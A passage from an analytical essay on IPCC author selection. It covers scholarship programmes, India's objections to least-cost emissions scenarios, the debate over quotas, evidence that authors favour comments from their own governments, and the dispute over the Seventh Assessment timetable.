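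After the IPCC shared the 2007 Nobel Peace Prize, it created a scholarship programme for young climate researchers from developing countries, especially the poorest. Karin Gustafsson, in her chapter of De Pryck and Hulme's book, counts 90 scholars over six rounds. Outside foundations paid for 86 of them and the IPCC's own scholarship fund paid for four. The board that oversees the fund was inactive for almost three years after 2016, and the secretariat was too small to run a bigger programme.

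It is unclear whether the programme has produced any IPCC authors. Member states repeatedly discussed following up on the scholars' progress and tying them more closely to the IPCC's work, but Gustafsson finds no evident result from those discussions up to 2018. The programme runs alongside the assessments, so someone can complete a scholarship without seeing how a chapter is written.

Chapter scientists are junior researchers who help authors with references, figures, consistency checks and records of review comments. In the physical science and impacts groups, individual chapter leaders hired them, often from their own institutions in rich countries, so the post gave useful experience to people who already had good connections. The mitigation group advertised the role to researchers in developing countries, who volunteered up to 30% of their time. Gustafsson warns that chapter scientists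 can easily be overworked, since the senior author decides what they do. But they can do more than clerical work. All the chapter scientists on the 2018 report about 1.5°C of warming contributed enough to be credited as contributing authors.

IPBES has the more ambitious model, because capacity building is part of its mandate. Its fellows work on assessments in a role equivalent to lead author, and they get a mentor and an annual training workshop. Studies that Gustafsson reviews suggest early-career researchers can match senior ones with proper guidance. But she calls the research on early-career researchers in the IPCC sparse, and none of the results she describes compares fellows or scholars with similar people who didn't get a place. The programmes look worthwhile, but nobody knows yet how many future authors they create.

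Training existing authors may matter as much. Masson-Delmotte hired a company to teach her working group how to run inclusive meetings and found the training "very useful". Her view is weak evidence because she was the company's client, but the training is cheap compared with the alternatives.

Selectors also use seats as training. A person involved in the IPCC told Standring and Lidskog that the best predictor of publishing in leading journals is belonging to an international network, and that becoming an IPCC author gets you into one. If that is right, it can make sense to appoint someone whose record isn't yet the strongest. That is reasonable, but anyone who defends the policy this way has to accept part of the case against quotas, that some seats will go to people with weaker records than other candidates.

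### India and the emissions scenarios

The hardest test for guaranteed seats is when a country has authors on a report and still thinks the report is unfair to it. India thinks this about emissions scenarios, which are computer-modelled accounts of how the world might limit warming.

Most of the scenarios in IPCC reports come from models that divide the world into regions and look for the cheapest way to meet a climate target. Suppose the world needs to cut another 100 tonnes of emissions, and that a tonne costs $20 to avoid in a poor region and $60 in a rich one. The model puts all the cuts in the poor region, because they cost $2,000 there and $6,000 in the other. (Real models are far more complicated, but this is the basic logic.)

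Thiagarajan Jayaraman, a scientist who represents India at the IPCC, objects to this on two grounds. The models take no proper account of history, although the rich countries caused much of the existing warming as they grew. They also neglect the energy that poor countries need in order to develop. India's position is that countries which became rich on fossil fuels should make the largest cuts. Jayaraman and two colleagues examined several hundred scenarios from the Sixth Assessment. By most accounts they found that South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa would still have below-average incomes in 2050. (The details need checking in their paper.)

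Modellers usually reply that a scenario describes where cuts happen, not who pays for them. In the example, the rich region could pay the full $2,000 and still save $4,000 compared with making the cuts at home. They are right, so a least-cost scenario is compatible with a very generous view of what the north owes. But the calculation doesn't make the rich region pay. If the money doesn't come, a government that treats the scenario as a plan has asked the poor region to bear the cost. India has good reason to doubt that transfers on that scale will happen.

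I think most readers would agree that the second reply is weaker than it first sounds. It holds that fairness is a value judgement, and that a panel that must be neutral on policy shouldn't build one into its models. People disagree about whether to divide the effort by past emissions, population or ability to pay, and separate studies work out what each rule would imply. The Sixth Assessment included a warning that most of its scenarios made no explicit assumptions about global equity.

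Minimising the total cost is also a value judgement, because it counts a dollar lost by a poor household the same as a dollar lost by a rich one.

Modellers can also point out that even if the rich countries stopped emitting very soon, the large emerging economies would still have to cut emissions deeply to meet the stricter targets. That doesn't answer the complaint about who should pay, but it means India would still have to make cuts under a fairer division of effort.

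Guaranteeing seats for more Indian authors would do little to settle this, because the IPCC assesses published scenarios, and its authors can only criticise those or explain their assumptions more clearly. Changing the scenarios would take modelling teams in India and Africa with the funding to build their own scenarios and publish them for the IPCC to assess.

### Do quotas narrow the pool?

The main objection to guaranteed seats is that they shorten the list selectors can choose from. If only 40 people understand a particular ice-sheet process, and 37 of them work in the north, a rule that reserves half the seats for the Global South will exclude people the chapter needs. The rule also gives more power to whoever controls that list. One of Standring and Lidskog's interviewees said that some countries nominate senior men who often know nothing about climate change.

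Quotas also encourage people to game them. Saheb has French and Algerian citizenship and works in Paris. She first applied through France, whose office warned her that the competition would be extremely tough. On its advice she applied through Algeria, with French support, and the IPCC selected her. She did nothing wrong, and by her own account her lack of an academic post might otherwise have counted against her. But her seat would help fill a quota for the Global South if the quota were based on citizenship, and not if it were based on workplace.

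Defenders of quotas reply that selectors make the pool too narrow before they consider regions. One person who had helped to choose authors told Standring and Lidskog that the selectors first voted for the people with the best scientific qualifications. Support staff then proposed names to improve regional balance and diversity, which brought the team to perhaps 80% of its size, and the selectors filled the remaining places by looking for missing disciplines. This order can make southern scientists look like additions to a team of the best people, even though the first vote may partly have reflected who publishes in well-known English-language journals. Another interviewee said that important researchers in Africa don't always score well on academic measures because research works differently there.

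The evidence supports both sides. Ho-Lem and colleagues found a large effect of English, which suggests that selection depends on more than scientific ability, although fluency is a real advantage on a panel that writes in English. The effects of income and university education suggest that many countries do have fewer specialists. The rise from 44% to 51% without a quota shows that the pool of candidates wasn't exhausted, but the selectors may have searched harder or there may have been more good candidates.

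Better evidence wouldn't be difficult to collect. A panel could take one narrow topic and pay people to search for experts in Spanish, Portuguese, French and Chinese publications and at regional institutes. The objection would be right for that topic if they found only a handful of qualified people whom the selectors didn't know, but finding dozens would mean the selectors had been looking in the wrong places.

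A panel could also use drafts and review records to compare which sections each author wrote after being appointed, how much of the text survived review and who answered the comments. Scoring authors' CVs wouldn't settle the matter, because the measures are themselves disputed. If authors appointed for balance contributed much less than others with the same free time, journal access and command of English, that would support the objection. If the gap disappeared once they had the same support, the panel would do better to spend its money on journal subscriptions and paid leave than on a search for more famous names.

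The effect of reserved seats on expertise probably differs between fields. A reserved seat is likely to reduce expertise little in a chapter on adaptation, where people with local knowledge are often the specialists, but could reduce it more in a chapter on ice sheets. A panel that wanted guarantees could therefore set them for the whole author team and let individual chapters vary.

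## Whether the choice of experts changes the findings

Arguments about quotas, academies and open calls matter most if different experts would reach different findings. That is hard to check, because the IPCC writes one report on each subject with one set of authors, and there is no other team's report to compare it with. Researchers can at least check whether authors treat comments from their own governments more favourably than those from others, because the IPCC publishes its drafts and governments' comments on them.

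### Comments from home

The political scientists Crippa and Bayer (2026) have done this for the summary of the IPCC's 2022 report on mitigation, in a working paper called *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*. They collected all 4,954 government comments on the 40-page draft. They then excluded comments that concerned several passages or raised several points, comments from the European Union (which has no single nationality), and purely editorial corrections, which left 3,646.

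Two research assistants then compared the draft with the authors' revised version. For each comment, they recorded whether the authors had changed the text to address it and whether the authors had deleted anything. They coded leniently, counting a change in the spirit of a comment as acceptance.

Crippa and Bayer then used the chapter references at the end of every passage in the summary to work out which author teams had handled each comment. For example, the United States asked why a figure showed solar and onshore wind with about the same capacity in 2020 but different shares of the electricity market. The figure was based on two chapters with 24 authors in total. Three of them worked at American universities, so the share of American academics was 12.5%. The authors rewrote the caption to explain the difference, and the comment counted as accepted.

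Nationality here means the country where an author works. For about three quarters of the authors, it was also their country of citizenship.

Countries with many scientists supply more authors and probably also write better comments, and some passages are easier to improve than others, so a simple comparison of acceptance rates would mislead. The statistical model therefore includes fixed effects for each country and each passage, which remove any advantage that a country has everywhere or that a passage gives to everyone. In effect, the model tests whether British comments are accepted more often than is usual for Britain on the passages where British authors are most numerous.

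It does, and so do other countries. Each extra percentage point of academics from the commenting country goes with a rise of about 0.7 points in the chance that the authors accept a comment. The predicted chance is 0.43 when the team includes no academics from that country, and 0.63 when they make up about a third of it. (Authors actually accepted 31% of all comments, so the gap of 20 points is more informative than either level.)

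A third is a large share, and the typical effect is smaller. British academics made up 12% of the team that wrote a passage on energy demand. At 0.007 per percentage point, that share raises the probability that the team accepts a comment from Britain by about 0.08. Crippa and Bayer report about 0.09, presumably because they used the unrounded estimate. If Britain sent 100 comments on such a passage, the team would accept eight or nine more than if it had no British academics.

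Governments can also have high acceptance rates with few or no authors of their own, as Belgium and St Lucia did.

The results for deletions are weaker. The predicted chance that a comment leads to a deletion rises from 0.04 to 0.08 as the share of co-national academics goes from its lowest to its highest, but the increase isn't statistically significant at the 5% level. It gets stronger in some of the paper's checks and disappears in others.

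### Favouritism or better comments?

Crippa and Bayer interpret the pattern as bias, but their method can't fully exclude an innocent explanation. Suppose Britain is unusually strong in research on energy demand. The bureau puts several British academics on that chapter, and the British ministry, which can ask their colleagues for advice, sends unusually good comments on it. The chapter's authors would then accept more British comments on energy demand without favouring anybody. The fixed effects don't remove this advantage, because it is specific to one country on one topic.

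The paper controls for each comment's length, readability and variety of vocabulary, and the result hardly changes, but none of these measures whether the comment was right. For editorial corrections, where favouritism should matter less, the paper finds no effect of nationality. However, this check used only 153 comments, and its margin of error is so wide that it could have missed an effect as large as the main one.

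Even real favouritism wouldn't necessarily make a summary less accurate. The American question about solar and wind power led to a clearer caption. Crippa and Bayer treat the scientists' draft as an approximation of the science, so any change a government requests looks like a move away from the science. Some changes surely are, but others correct mistakes.

This would be fairly easy to test because the comments are already public. A researcher could remove the countries' names and ask specialists to judge whether each comment was correct and useful. If comments from home still did better than equally good comments from abroad, the evidence of favouritism would be much stronger.

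### Why blame careers?

Crippa and Bayer conclude that academics accommodate their governments voluntarily, because it helps their careers. They doubt that governments pressure their own scientists, because pressure should work best on people a government employs directly, and they find no clear effect for authors who work outside universities and research institutes.

I don't think the numbers support that contrast very well. The table gives the rise in percentage points for each extra point of co-nationals on the team. An asterisk marks estimates that aren't statistically significant at the 5% level.

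| Co-nationals counted | Authors accept the comment | Same, without comments on which the coders disagreed | Authors delete text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| University academics | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2* |
| Academics and research institute staff | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1* |
| Officials, company staff and others | 0.5* | 0.6 | 0.0* |

In the first column, the estimate for authors outside research is only slightly smaller than the one for academics, but much less precise. In the second, the two estimates are the same size, and the one for authors outside research is statistically significant. This group is also small, and it combines staff of national ministries, who were roughly a dozen people or about 5% of all authors, with people from companies, international organisations and elsewhere. There were too few officials to tell whether they resist their governments' comments.

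The career argument, in which an author can gain in two ways, may still be right. A government may reward a helpful scientist with a seat on a national commission or support for an international post. It may also put more research money into topics that IPCC reports emphasise, some of which an author working on those topics can then win. Gaining through research money seems more plausible in the IPCC, because governments don't see which author accepted their comment and so can't easily reward loyalty.

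To support this argument, Crippa and Bayer sent a survey to all 1,201 people who wrote the Fifth and Sixth Assessment Reports, and 225 replied. Of these, 60% gave greater visibility in their field as a reason for becoming authors, 27% gave the chance to influence research funding, and 26% gave future academic or political appointments. Two thirds said IPCC reports affect national research priorities. Almost half had experienced, or heard other authors describe, a conflict between protecting the report's integrity and promoting their own research.

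These answers make the incentives believable, but they don't show that anyone acted on those incentives when a comment came from their home country. Promoting one's own research also differs from helping one's government, although the two sometimes coincide.

An experiment in the survey came closer to testing the behaviour. Each author read six invented draft statements, each with an invented government comment, and said whether they would change the text. The survey randomly attributed each comment to the author's own country or another one. The 167 authors in the main analysis showed no favouritism. They were about 5 percentage points less likely to accept a comment from home, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers estimated that they would have needed about 400 people to detect an effect of that size. The 19 participants who worked outside research rejected comments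 from home noticeably more often, but that group is very small to draw conclusions from.

Crippa and Bayer suggest that the experiment differed from real IPCC work in two ways. Authors had no underlying report to justify a decision, and each decision was visibly their own, whereas IPCC authors decide as a team. Both differences might have made them wary of looking like nationalists. This explanation could be true, but the researchers admit that they came up with it after seeing the results, which were the opposite of what they had predicted.

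If visibility discourages favouritism, a panel could publish the name of the author who decided on each comment, but a government could then see which of its scientists had rejected its comments. Having authors from other countries handle each government's comments would be safer, and the panel would only need to know where its authors work.

### Would independent selection help?

If career incentives explain the pattern, it doesn't matter much who nominated an academic or what her nationality is. Even if she had answered an open call, she would go back to the same university afterwards and apply to the same national funder. On this theory, the members of the UN's AI panel who work at American universities depend partly on American research money, whichever country the UN lists them under.

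The AI panel avoids the specific problem that Crippa and Bayer studied because, under its rules, governments don't comment on its drafts. This would be true even if governments had picked all 40 members. Members can still promote their own research, which is close to what Tucker and colleagues complained about in the panel's choice of topics.

The career theory also predicts that countries with many scientists on a team gain the most from the bias. They already have more authors, and those authors may also favour comments from home. The United States, Britain, Germany, Japan and India together supplied nearly four in ten of the 2022 mitigation report's authors. A government with no authors on a chapter doesn't get this help, however good its relations with the bureau are. Choosing authors from more countries would spread the advantage more widely but wouldn't remove it.

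### Economists, engineers and an institute in Austria

Author teams differ in more than nationality. *Patterns of authorship in the IPCC Working Group III report*, by Corbera and his colleagues, showed that a small number of the mitigation authors in the Fifth Assessment did most of the collaborating. Two of the same researchers then looked at whose work the IPCC report cited.

Hughes and Paterson (2017), in *Narrowing the climate field*, identified 44 especially well-connected or heavily cited people among the 279 authors. Of the 44, 39 were men, 27 were European and 17 were economists. The 38 most cited authors received 53% of the report's citations to its own authors' work. The report cited no work by 71 of its authors except earlier IPCC reports. Those 71 included 49% of the authors from the Global South and 12% of those from the Global North.

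One institution that stood out was the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Austria, which coordinates large modelling exercises on energy and emissions. Only 19 of the 279 authors had ever worked there, but 99 had either worked there or written papers with someone who had. This wider group included 34 of the 44 leading authors and 53% of the people who wrote the Summary for Policymakers. Fourteen of the report's 16 chapters cited one IIASA project, the Global Energy Assessment.

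Authors also influence the literature that they later assess. At the first meeting of the chapter teams in July 2011, the organisers asked them to look for gaps in the published research and consider how to fill them before the deadline in October 2013. Experienced authors knew about this practice and had colleagues ready to help. One modeller had 73 publications in the report's references. In a survey by Hughes and Paterson, 67% of the leading group said that they had published work to fill gaps in the current report, compared with 46% of other participants. (Only 62 authors replied to the survey, so the first figure may rest on about a dozen people.)

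This practice is useful if a report needs an answer that nobody has published. It also means that selecting an author can affect which papers exist for the panel to assess, as well as how it assesses them. The choice of experts could plausibly change the findings in this way, but the effect would take years to appear, so a study of draft texts would not detect it.

However, we can't tell from these figures how different authors would have written the report. A panel ought to recruit people who have published a lot on its subject, and such people will naturally have many citations. A team with more sociologists might still have relied on IIASA's scenarios if nobody else had published comparable ones. Corbera himself thinks the shortage of authors trained in the south may reflect a structural problem that the IPCC can't address. Choosing different authors can only partly make up for a narrow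 literature, as the dispute over India and the emissions scenarios showed.

Matthew Paterson, a co-author of both studies, writes in a post for CIPS that their results don't undermine the IPCC's general conclusions, such as that climate change is happening. He expects that a broader team would change the findings on the details of policy, including which measures might work and who would gain or lose from them. Economists and engineers dominated the mitigation team, which had little expertise, for instance, in what drives households to use more energy or in the politics of negotiations.

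He also claims, more radically, that the panel can reach consensus only because its authors come from a narrow range of disciplines and countries. He thinks consensus would be impossible with a broader team, though its report would probably contain more useful ideas. Nobody has tested this, and "impossible" seems too strong, since a broad team could agree on some things and describe its disagreements on others. But he is right that agreement means less when the people who agree had similar training and use similar models.

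### Do scientists play down bad news?

A panel's findings can also depend on habits that nearly all of its candidates share. In *Climate change prediction*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argue that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". Scientists value restraint and dispassion, so they ask for more evidence before accepting an alarming conclusion than a reassuring one. They may also fear that critics will accuse them of exaggerating.

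Some of their best evidence comes from sea level. In its 2001 report the IPCC projected an average rise of less than 2 millimetres a year, but between 1993 and 2006 the sea rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. Summer sea ice in the Arctic also shrank much faster than the models had projected. None of the IPCC's projections up to that time included the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost could release, even though permafrost holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere.

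Brysse and colleagues also report evidence that fits their theory less well. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, projected more warming than later occurred, and its median projection for sea level was also too high. The temperature projections in the next three reports, taken together, were about right. On hurricanes, the IPCC made a slightly stronger claim than a separate group of ten experts did. The studies Brysse and colleagues rely on share some of their data, so they aren't fully independent.

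Some climate scientists reject the broader claim that their field missed the danger. In Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence*, the Harvard researcher Alexis Berg says that scientists have made broadly consistent projections since at least the 1980s. That is a fair reply to the claim that they got the whole subject wrong, but they may still have been too cautious about ice, where the models were weakest.

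By most accounts, Michael Oppenheimer, a co-author of the paper on least drama, and other colleagues made a related argument in 2007 that the search for consensus had led the IPCC to leave poorly understood losses from ice sheets out of its projected range for sea level. (The argument needs checking in the original article.) If they were right, the problem came partly from the procedure, because authors who could not agree on a number for these losses gave a range without it, and readers could easily mistake that for a complete range.

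Changing who picks the experts seems unlikely to solve this problem. An academy or a secretary-general would recruit from the same profession, and Ressa described a similar pull towards the centre on the AI panel, where no government approves the text. It would probably help more to require authors to report the worst outcome they can't rule out and how many of them take it seriously. This would matter most for rare disasters, where much of the expected harm may come from outcomes that a consensus leaves out.

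### Nomination, authorship and approval

Governments can influence an IPCC report by nominating its authors, commenting on drafts and bargaining over the final wording. People often treat evidence of any such influence as evidence against government nomination, but ending nomination would leave the other two powers in place.

There is almost no direct evidence on the effect of nomination. Crippa and Bayer could not get complete nomination records, so they could not compare government-nominated authors with other authors. Instead, they checked whether governments sent more comments on passages their own nationals were responsible for, a pattern that might suggest governments had tried to place authors there. They found no such pattern across 42 governments and 152 passages.

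This is mildly reassuring, but a government with a sympathetic author in an influential position might not need to comment, because it would already like the draft. Counting comments also can't show what a critic would have written if her ministry had nominated her.

The evidence on authorship is better, but Crippa and Bayer matched comments to authors only for the written stage. In the approval session that follows, any other delegation can challenge a sentence that Britain had changed in its favour through written comments. A government with no authors on the chapter can also press its case again there. The approved summary may therefore be more or less biased than the revised draft, and Crippa and Bayer didn't measure which.

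Government approval can affect a report's findings regardless of who drafted it. For *The Global Politics of Scientific Consensus*, Hai digitised records of negotiations between states at the IPCC and found that states try to move the panel's account of the scientific consensus towards their bargaining positions in the climate talks. Choosing authors independently wouldn't remove that motive, and might strengthen it if governments had less confidence in the draft.

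The Seventh Assessment may not show whether government nomination leads authors to favour comments from their own country. The American government didn't nominate the Americans writing it, so if they still favoured American comments, nomination could hardly be the cause. But a government that means to withdraw may send no comments for them to favour.

If the IPCC released its nomination records, researchers could still compare authors from the same country by who nominated them. They could see whether those nominated by their government accepted more comments from their home country than those nominated by observer organisations or bureau members. They would need to compare people in the same field and at the same career stage, and to account for teams making decisions together. The IPCC could release the records in a form that protects unsuccessful candidates.

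### One question, several panels

No study has put the same question to panels chosen in different ways, though this would be the most useful evidence for someone designing a new panel. The hurricane assessments come close, since the IPCC and the group of ten experts examined the same subject and reached similar conclusions. But they wrote at different times, read much of the same research and came from the same small field. Their agreement could mean that selection didn't matter, or that both sets of selectors picked similar people.

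Comparing existing panels wouldn't show whether the choice of experts changes the findings either. The UN's AI panel differs from the IPCC in subject, size, deadline and approval rules, as well as in how it chose its members. Any of these could explain a difference in how frank the two are. And if Pielke's prediction about the IPCC's chapter on climate extremes turns out to be right, that may be because the literature moved in the same direction, not because of who was chosen.

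A proper test would be feasible on a narrow question, such as how likely volcanic eruptions of a certain size are, or how much food the world could grow after one. Governments would nominate one pool of candidates, academies another, and an open call would supply a third. The same selectors would pick a panel from each pool, using the same criteria, and give all the panels the same papers, budget and deadline. Governments would have no role in the text, so government approval couldn't explain any difference in the findings.

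Three panels wouldn't be enough, because two groups from the same pool would also disagree somewhat by chance. With at least two panels per pool, researchers could compare the differences between pools with the differences within them. They should compare more than the central estimates, because a panel of government nominees might give the same best guess as the others but leave out an awkward scenario or describe the same evidence with less confidence. The researchers would need to decide which omissions counted before reading the reports, because each side would otherwise find some in the other's report.

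## Whether government ownership brings political acceptance

Governments own a panel when they are its members, decide what it studies and approve what it publishes. Whatever this does to the findings, its defenders expect governments to accept a report more readily if it belongs to them. Acceptance can mean at least four things:

1. A government attends. It sends delegates to meetings and comments on drafts.
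2. It endorses the findings, for instance by approving a summary.
3. It cites them in a negotiation, a law or a court case.
4. It acts on them, which means doing something it would not otherwise have done.

The later steps are harder to measure than attendance. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026) records 106 of the 195 member countries at the panel's March 2026 session in Bangkok. Nobody can count the actions a report leads to in the same way, because that requires knowing what a government would have done without the report. Governments also skip steps. A ministry that has never sent anyone to the IPCC can still use the panel's sea-level projections to plan a harbour.

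### The group that the IPCC replaced

Some of the best evidence that government ownership brings political acceptance comes from the IPCC's origins. Scientific conferences in the mid-1980s had produced strong consensus statements on climate change, but Pearce and Mahony report that many people thought governments needed something more before they would act. The Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases did not provide it. The US government and the World Meteorological Organization's executive council negotiated a replacement, the IPCC, whose members would be states. The IPCC published its first assessment in 1990, and by 1992 governments had agreed on the UN climate convention.

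The advisory group and the IPCC had the same subject, two of the same sponsors and much of the same science to work from, so this comparison is closer than most. But the IPCC was also a far larger effort, and public concern about the climate was rising quickly when it started. Governments might have negotiated a treaty anyway. (Pearce and Mahony rely on a 1998 history by Shardul Agrawala, which is the place to check how much the states themselves cared about ownership.)

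Membership also didn't give every state a sense of ownership. The IPCC was at first supposed to debate responses to climate change as well as assess the science. Several developing countries feared that the West's dominance of climate science would let it dictate climate policy, and India was among those that wanted the negotiating role removed. In 1990 the talks moved to a separate committee. Pearce and Mahony partly attribute India's low participation in the IPCC to a widespread suspicion that the panel served Western diplomacy. So India was formally a part-owner from early on but didn't trust the reports much. It has since become one of the panel's most active members, though mostly to slow down the latest assessment.

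### Biodiversity before and after IPBES

Biodiversity offers a second comparison. The UN Environment Programme commissioned the Global Biodiversity Assessment of 1995, which the parties to the biodiversity convention largely ignored. The Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, which ran from 2001 to 2005, was closer to governments. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan had called for it, and its board included representatives of the environmental conventions alongside UN agencies, businesses and campaign groups. But no plenary of states approved its text. By most accounts about 1,360 experts took part, and the assessment made "ecosystem services", the benefits that people get from nature, a standard term among researchers, while early reviews found little effect on government decisions. (The details of both assessments need checking in their own reports and evaluations.)

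People who wanted a permanent panel on biodiversity could therefore argue that good science with a weak mandate had been tried twice. They could also point to the IPCC, whose success prompted the creation of IPBES, according to Pearce and Mahony. States approved the summary of the IPBES global assessment in 2019, and in 2022 the parties to the biodiversity convention reportedly cited that assessment in their new global framework, which takes IPBES to the third step. (The citation needs checking in the framework itself.)

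The comparison makes IPBES look slightly better than it should, because the Millennium Assessment had already spent four years teaching officials the vocabulary. A third assessment would probably have had a better-prepared audience whoever owned it.

### The Paris temperature goal

The IPCC's supporters usually point to the 2015 Paris Agreement, in which states promised to hold warming "well below" 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Keating (2026) notes in *Q&A* that the Fifth Assessment Report has often been credited with informing this goal.

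Government ownership plausibly helped here. Governments had approved the report's summaries in 2013 and 2014, so a delegation in Paris could hardly dispute sentences its own colleagues had accepted a year or two before. Ownership may also help in court. Hindustan Times' *Ahead of COP31, an impasse over when the next big climate warning* reports that the International Court of Justice relied primarily on IPCC reports in its July 2025 opinion on what states must do about climate change.

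However, the IPCC is supposed to be neutral on policy and didn't recommend a target. Small island states had demanded a 1.5°C limit for years before Paris, and had a strong reason to want it whatever the IPCC wrote. The report gave them evidence, which other governments had already approved. That is a real contribution, but a smaller one than persuading governments to adopt a goal they hadn't considered.

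The fourth step has gone much less well. Pearce and Mahony point out that global emissions have continued to rise since 1988. Bianet's *Holding climate science hostage* (2026), an essay by someone who has contributed to IPCC reports for over three decades, describes governments accepting the reports in marathon sessions and then delaying action. It cites a UN estimate that the world would warm by about 2.6°C this century even if every country kept its current pledge. The figure might have been higher without the IPCC, but nobody can say by how much.

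### Approving a report and refusing to welcome it

When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, they also invited the IPCC to write a special report on 1.5°C of warming. Governments could hardly have had more ownership of the report, since they also agreed its outline, commented on its drafts and approved its summary line by line in October 2018.

Two months later, at the UN climate conference in Katowice, Poland, most countries wanted a decision that would "welcome" the report. By most accounts the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait would agree only to "note" it. The talks on that text collapsed, and the conference eventually welcomed the report's "timely completion", which committed nobody to its contents. The United States had also reportedly stated, when the IPCC approved the summary, that this did not mean it endorsed the findings. (The wording needs checking in the conference's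 decision and the records of both meetings.)

So governments can approve a report in the IPCC and still decline to endorse it in negotiations. The four states sent delegates to Katowice to avoid commitments, and their approval in the IPCC did not bind them there.

This case is usually cited as a failure of government ownership, but it also provides some evidence in favour of it. The four governments ended up arguing over a verb. They could not easily contest the numbers in the summary because they had been in the session that approved them. If they had played no part in the report, they could simply have called it wrong.

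### An assessment that three governments wouldn't fully approve

The International Assessment of Agricultural Knowledge, Science and Technology for Development (IAASTD) had a different kind of ownership. The World Bank and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization started it, and it finished in 2008. By most accounts, its bureau had 60 members, half from governments and half from outside, including farmers' groups, consumer groups, campaigners, companies and research bodies. About 400 experts wrote the reports.

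Governments met in Johannesburg in April 2008 to approve the summaries. Nearly 60 did so. Australia, Canada and the United States withheld full approval and had their reservations printed with the report. The disputed subjects included trade and genetically modified crops, and some of the large agrochemical companies had already walked out over the treatment of biotechnology. (All of these details need checking in the IAASTD synthesis report.)

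Sharing the bureau with non-state groups didn't win over the governments whose farm policies the report criticised, or keep the companies involved. But the mixed bureau can't fairly take all the blame, because the same three governments might have objected to the same sentences from any bureau. The approval rule made more difference. Because a government could record its dissent by name, the majority could keep wording that the three disliked. Under a stricter consensus rule, the United States would have had a good chance of softening those passages, and the report might have won fuller approval by criticising less.

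IAASTD also had no permanent body, so nobody had a duty to update it or put it on the agenda of the next negotiation. The nuclear-war study of the 1980s had much the same problem. The lack of a permanent body may have limited IAASTD's influence on governments as much as the three missing approvals did.

### The United States leaves

In January 2026, President Trump ordered the United States out of 66 international organisations. Hindustan Times reports that they included the IPCC and the UN climate convention. IPBES was reportedly also on the list, but this needs checking against the order.

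The United States helped to design the IPCC and became its biggest funder, which gave it more ownership than almost any other member. Its exit in 2026 counts against the theory that ownership brings acceptance, but its earlier record offers some support. The United States had belonged to the IPCC for 37 years under presidents of both parties. The first Trump administration announced that it would leave the Paris Agreement but still sent delegates to the IPCC, and they took part in approving the 1.5°C summary. Membership seems to have kept an unsympathetic government participating for those four years, though it did not stop the more hostile second Trump administration from leaving.

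The administration that left the IPCC also voted against the UN's AI panel, whose text no government approves, so it isn't clear that removing government ownership would have worked better. The exit is also easy to reverse, because the IPCC is open to any member of its parent organisations and a later president could send a delegation to the next session.

### Two years and ten months without a timetable

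The dispute over the Seventh Assessment's timetable is the most serious evidence against the idea that ownership brings acceptance, because it involves governments that stayed in the panel. *FNs klimapanel stopper ikke opp* (Øvrebø, 2026) reports that in earlier rounds states routinely followed the advice of the scientists in charge about when to publish. This time they began arguing in January 2024 and still had not agreed on any dates in December 2026.

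They disagree about the global stocktake, a review held every five years of the world's progress towards the Paris goals. The second one ends in November 2028 at COP33, that year's UN climate conference. An IPCC assessment takes about seven years, so the two cycles don't stay aligned. The panel anticipated this. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) describes three remedies it considered in 2017: shortening its cycle to five years, extending it to ten with an update halfway, or keeping it at seven and writing special reports for each stocktake. A task group worked on the question until 2020 but couldn't recommend any of them.

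At the January 2024 session in Istanbul, governments agreed that the synthesis report would appear by late 2029, after the three working group reports, but they could not agree on when those three should appear. Hindustan Times' *IPCC to deliver 'synthesis' report only by end of 2029* reports that India and other developing countries were already objecting to a faster schedule, which they blamed on rich countries led by the United States. In Sofia that summer, the scientists who co-chair the working groups proposed finishing all three reports between May and August 2028. About a dozen states led by Saudi Arabia, Russia, India and China opposed a faster schedule, according to Business Standard's *IPCC gathers in China to draft outlines of seventh assessment report*.

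Sessions in Hangzhou, Lima and Bangkok also failed to settle the timetable. In Lima, in October 2025, the panel adopted a stopgap decision that let work continue through 2026. By then the authors were already in place. One scientist had told Carbon Brief that it would be hard to accept a nomination without knowing when the work would take place.

In Addis Ababa in October 2026, delegates at least narrowed the choice. They started with a paper from the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, produced seven options in a contact group, and cut them to four:

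| | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Mitigation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Option 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| Option 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| Option 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| Option 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

Option 1 is a slightly revised version of the co-chairs' proposal. Option 3 comes from submissions by Saudi Arabia and India. All three reports would come out before COP33 under Options 1 and 4, two under Option 2, and only one under Option 3.

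The stocktake's technical phase, in which experts and officials review the evidence, ends in June 2028. None of the four options would deliver more than the physical science report by then. Antigua and Barbuda had suggested publishing all three reports between February and April 2028, which would have met that deadline, but the proposal didn't make the final list. Even the fast camp's schedule would deliver the other two reports in time for the ministers but too late for the technical phase.

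A ten-month delay that made the mitigation report miss COP33 by eight months would leave it waiting more than four years for another stocktake, since the next one after 2028 isn't due until 2033. The slow camp may still consider the delay small. Governments could use the report for national targets and much else in the meantime, which is roughly India's reply. Its representative, Jayaraman, called it "short-sighted" to think the IPCC's value rests only on the 2028 talks.

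### Who wanted what

The fast camp is the larger one and includes European countries, small island states, the least developed countries and much of Latin America. ETV Bharat's *IPCC Urges End To Deadlock Over Climate Science Reports* (2026) reports that, just before the Addis Ababa session, ministers from 35 mostly European and small-island nations signed a letter criticising "those whose entrenched interests are at odds with reducing greenhouse gases".

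Saudi Arabia, India, Russia, Iran, Iraq, Algeria, Syria and Belarus preferred 2029 for both the impacts report and the mitigation report. China has also pushed for delay. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) counts Kenya among the most vocal countries on this side, though in Addis Ababa Kenya spoke mainly about principles for including developing countries.

Several African governments took a position in between. Zambia thought the panel could finish in time for the stocktake and still include developing countries properly, if it avoided overlapping reviews and gave those countries more support. Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026) reports similar views from Guinea, Tanzania and the Democratic Republic of Congo.

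### Inclusion or delay?

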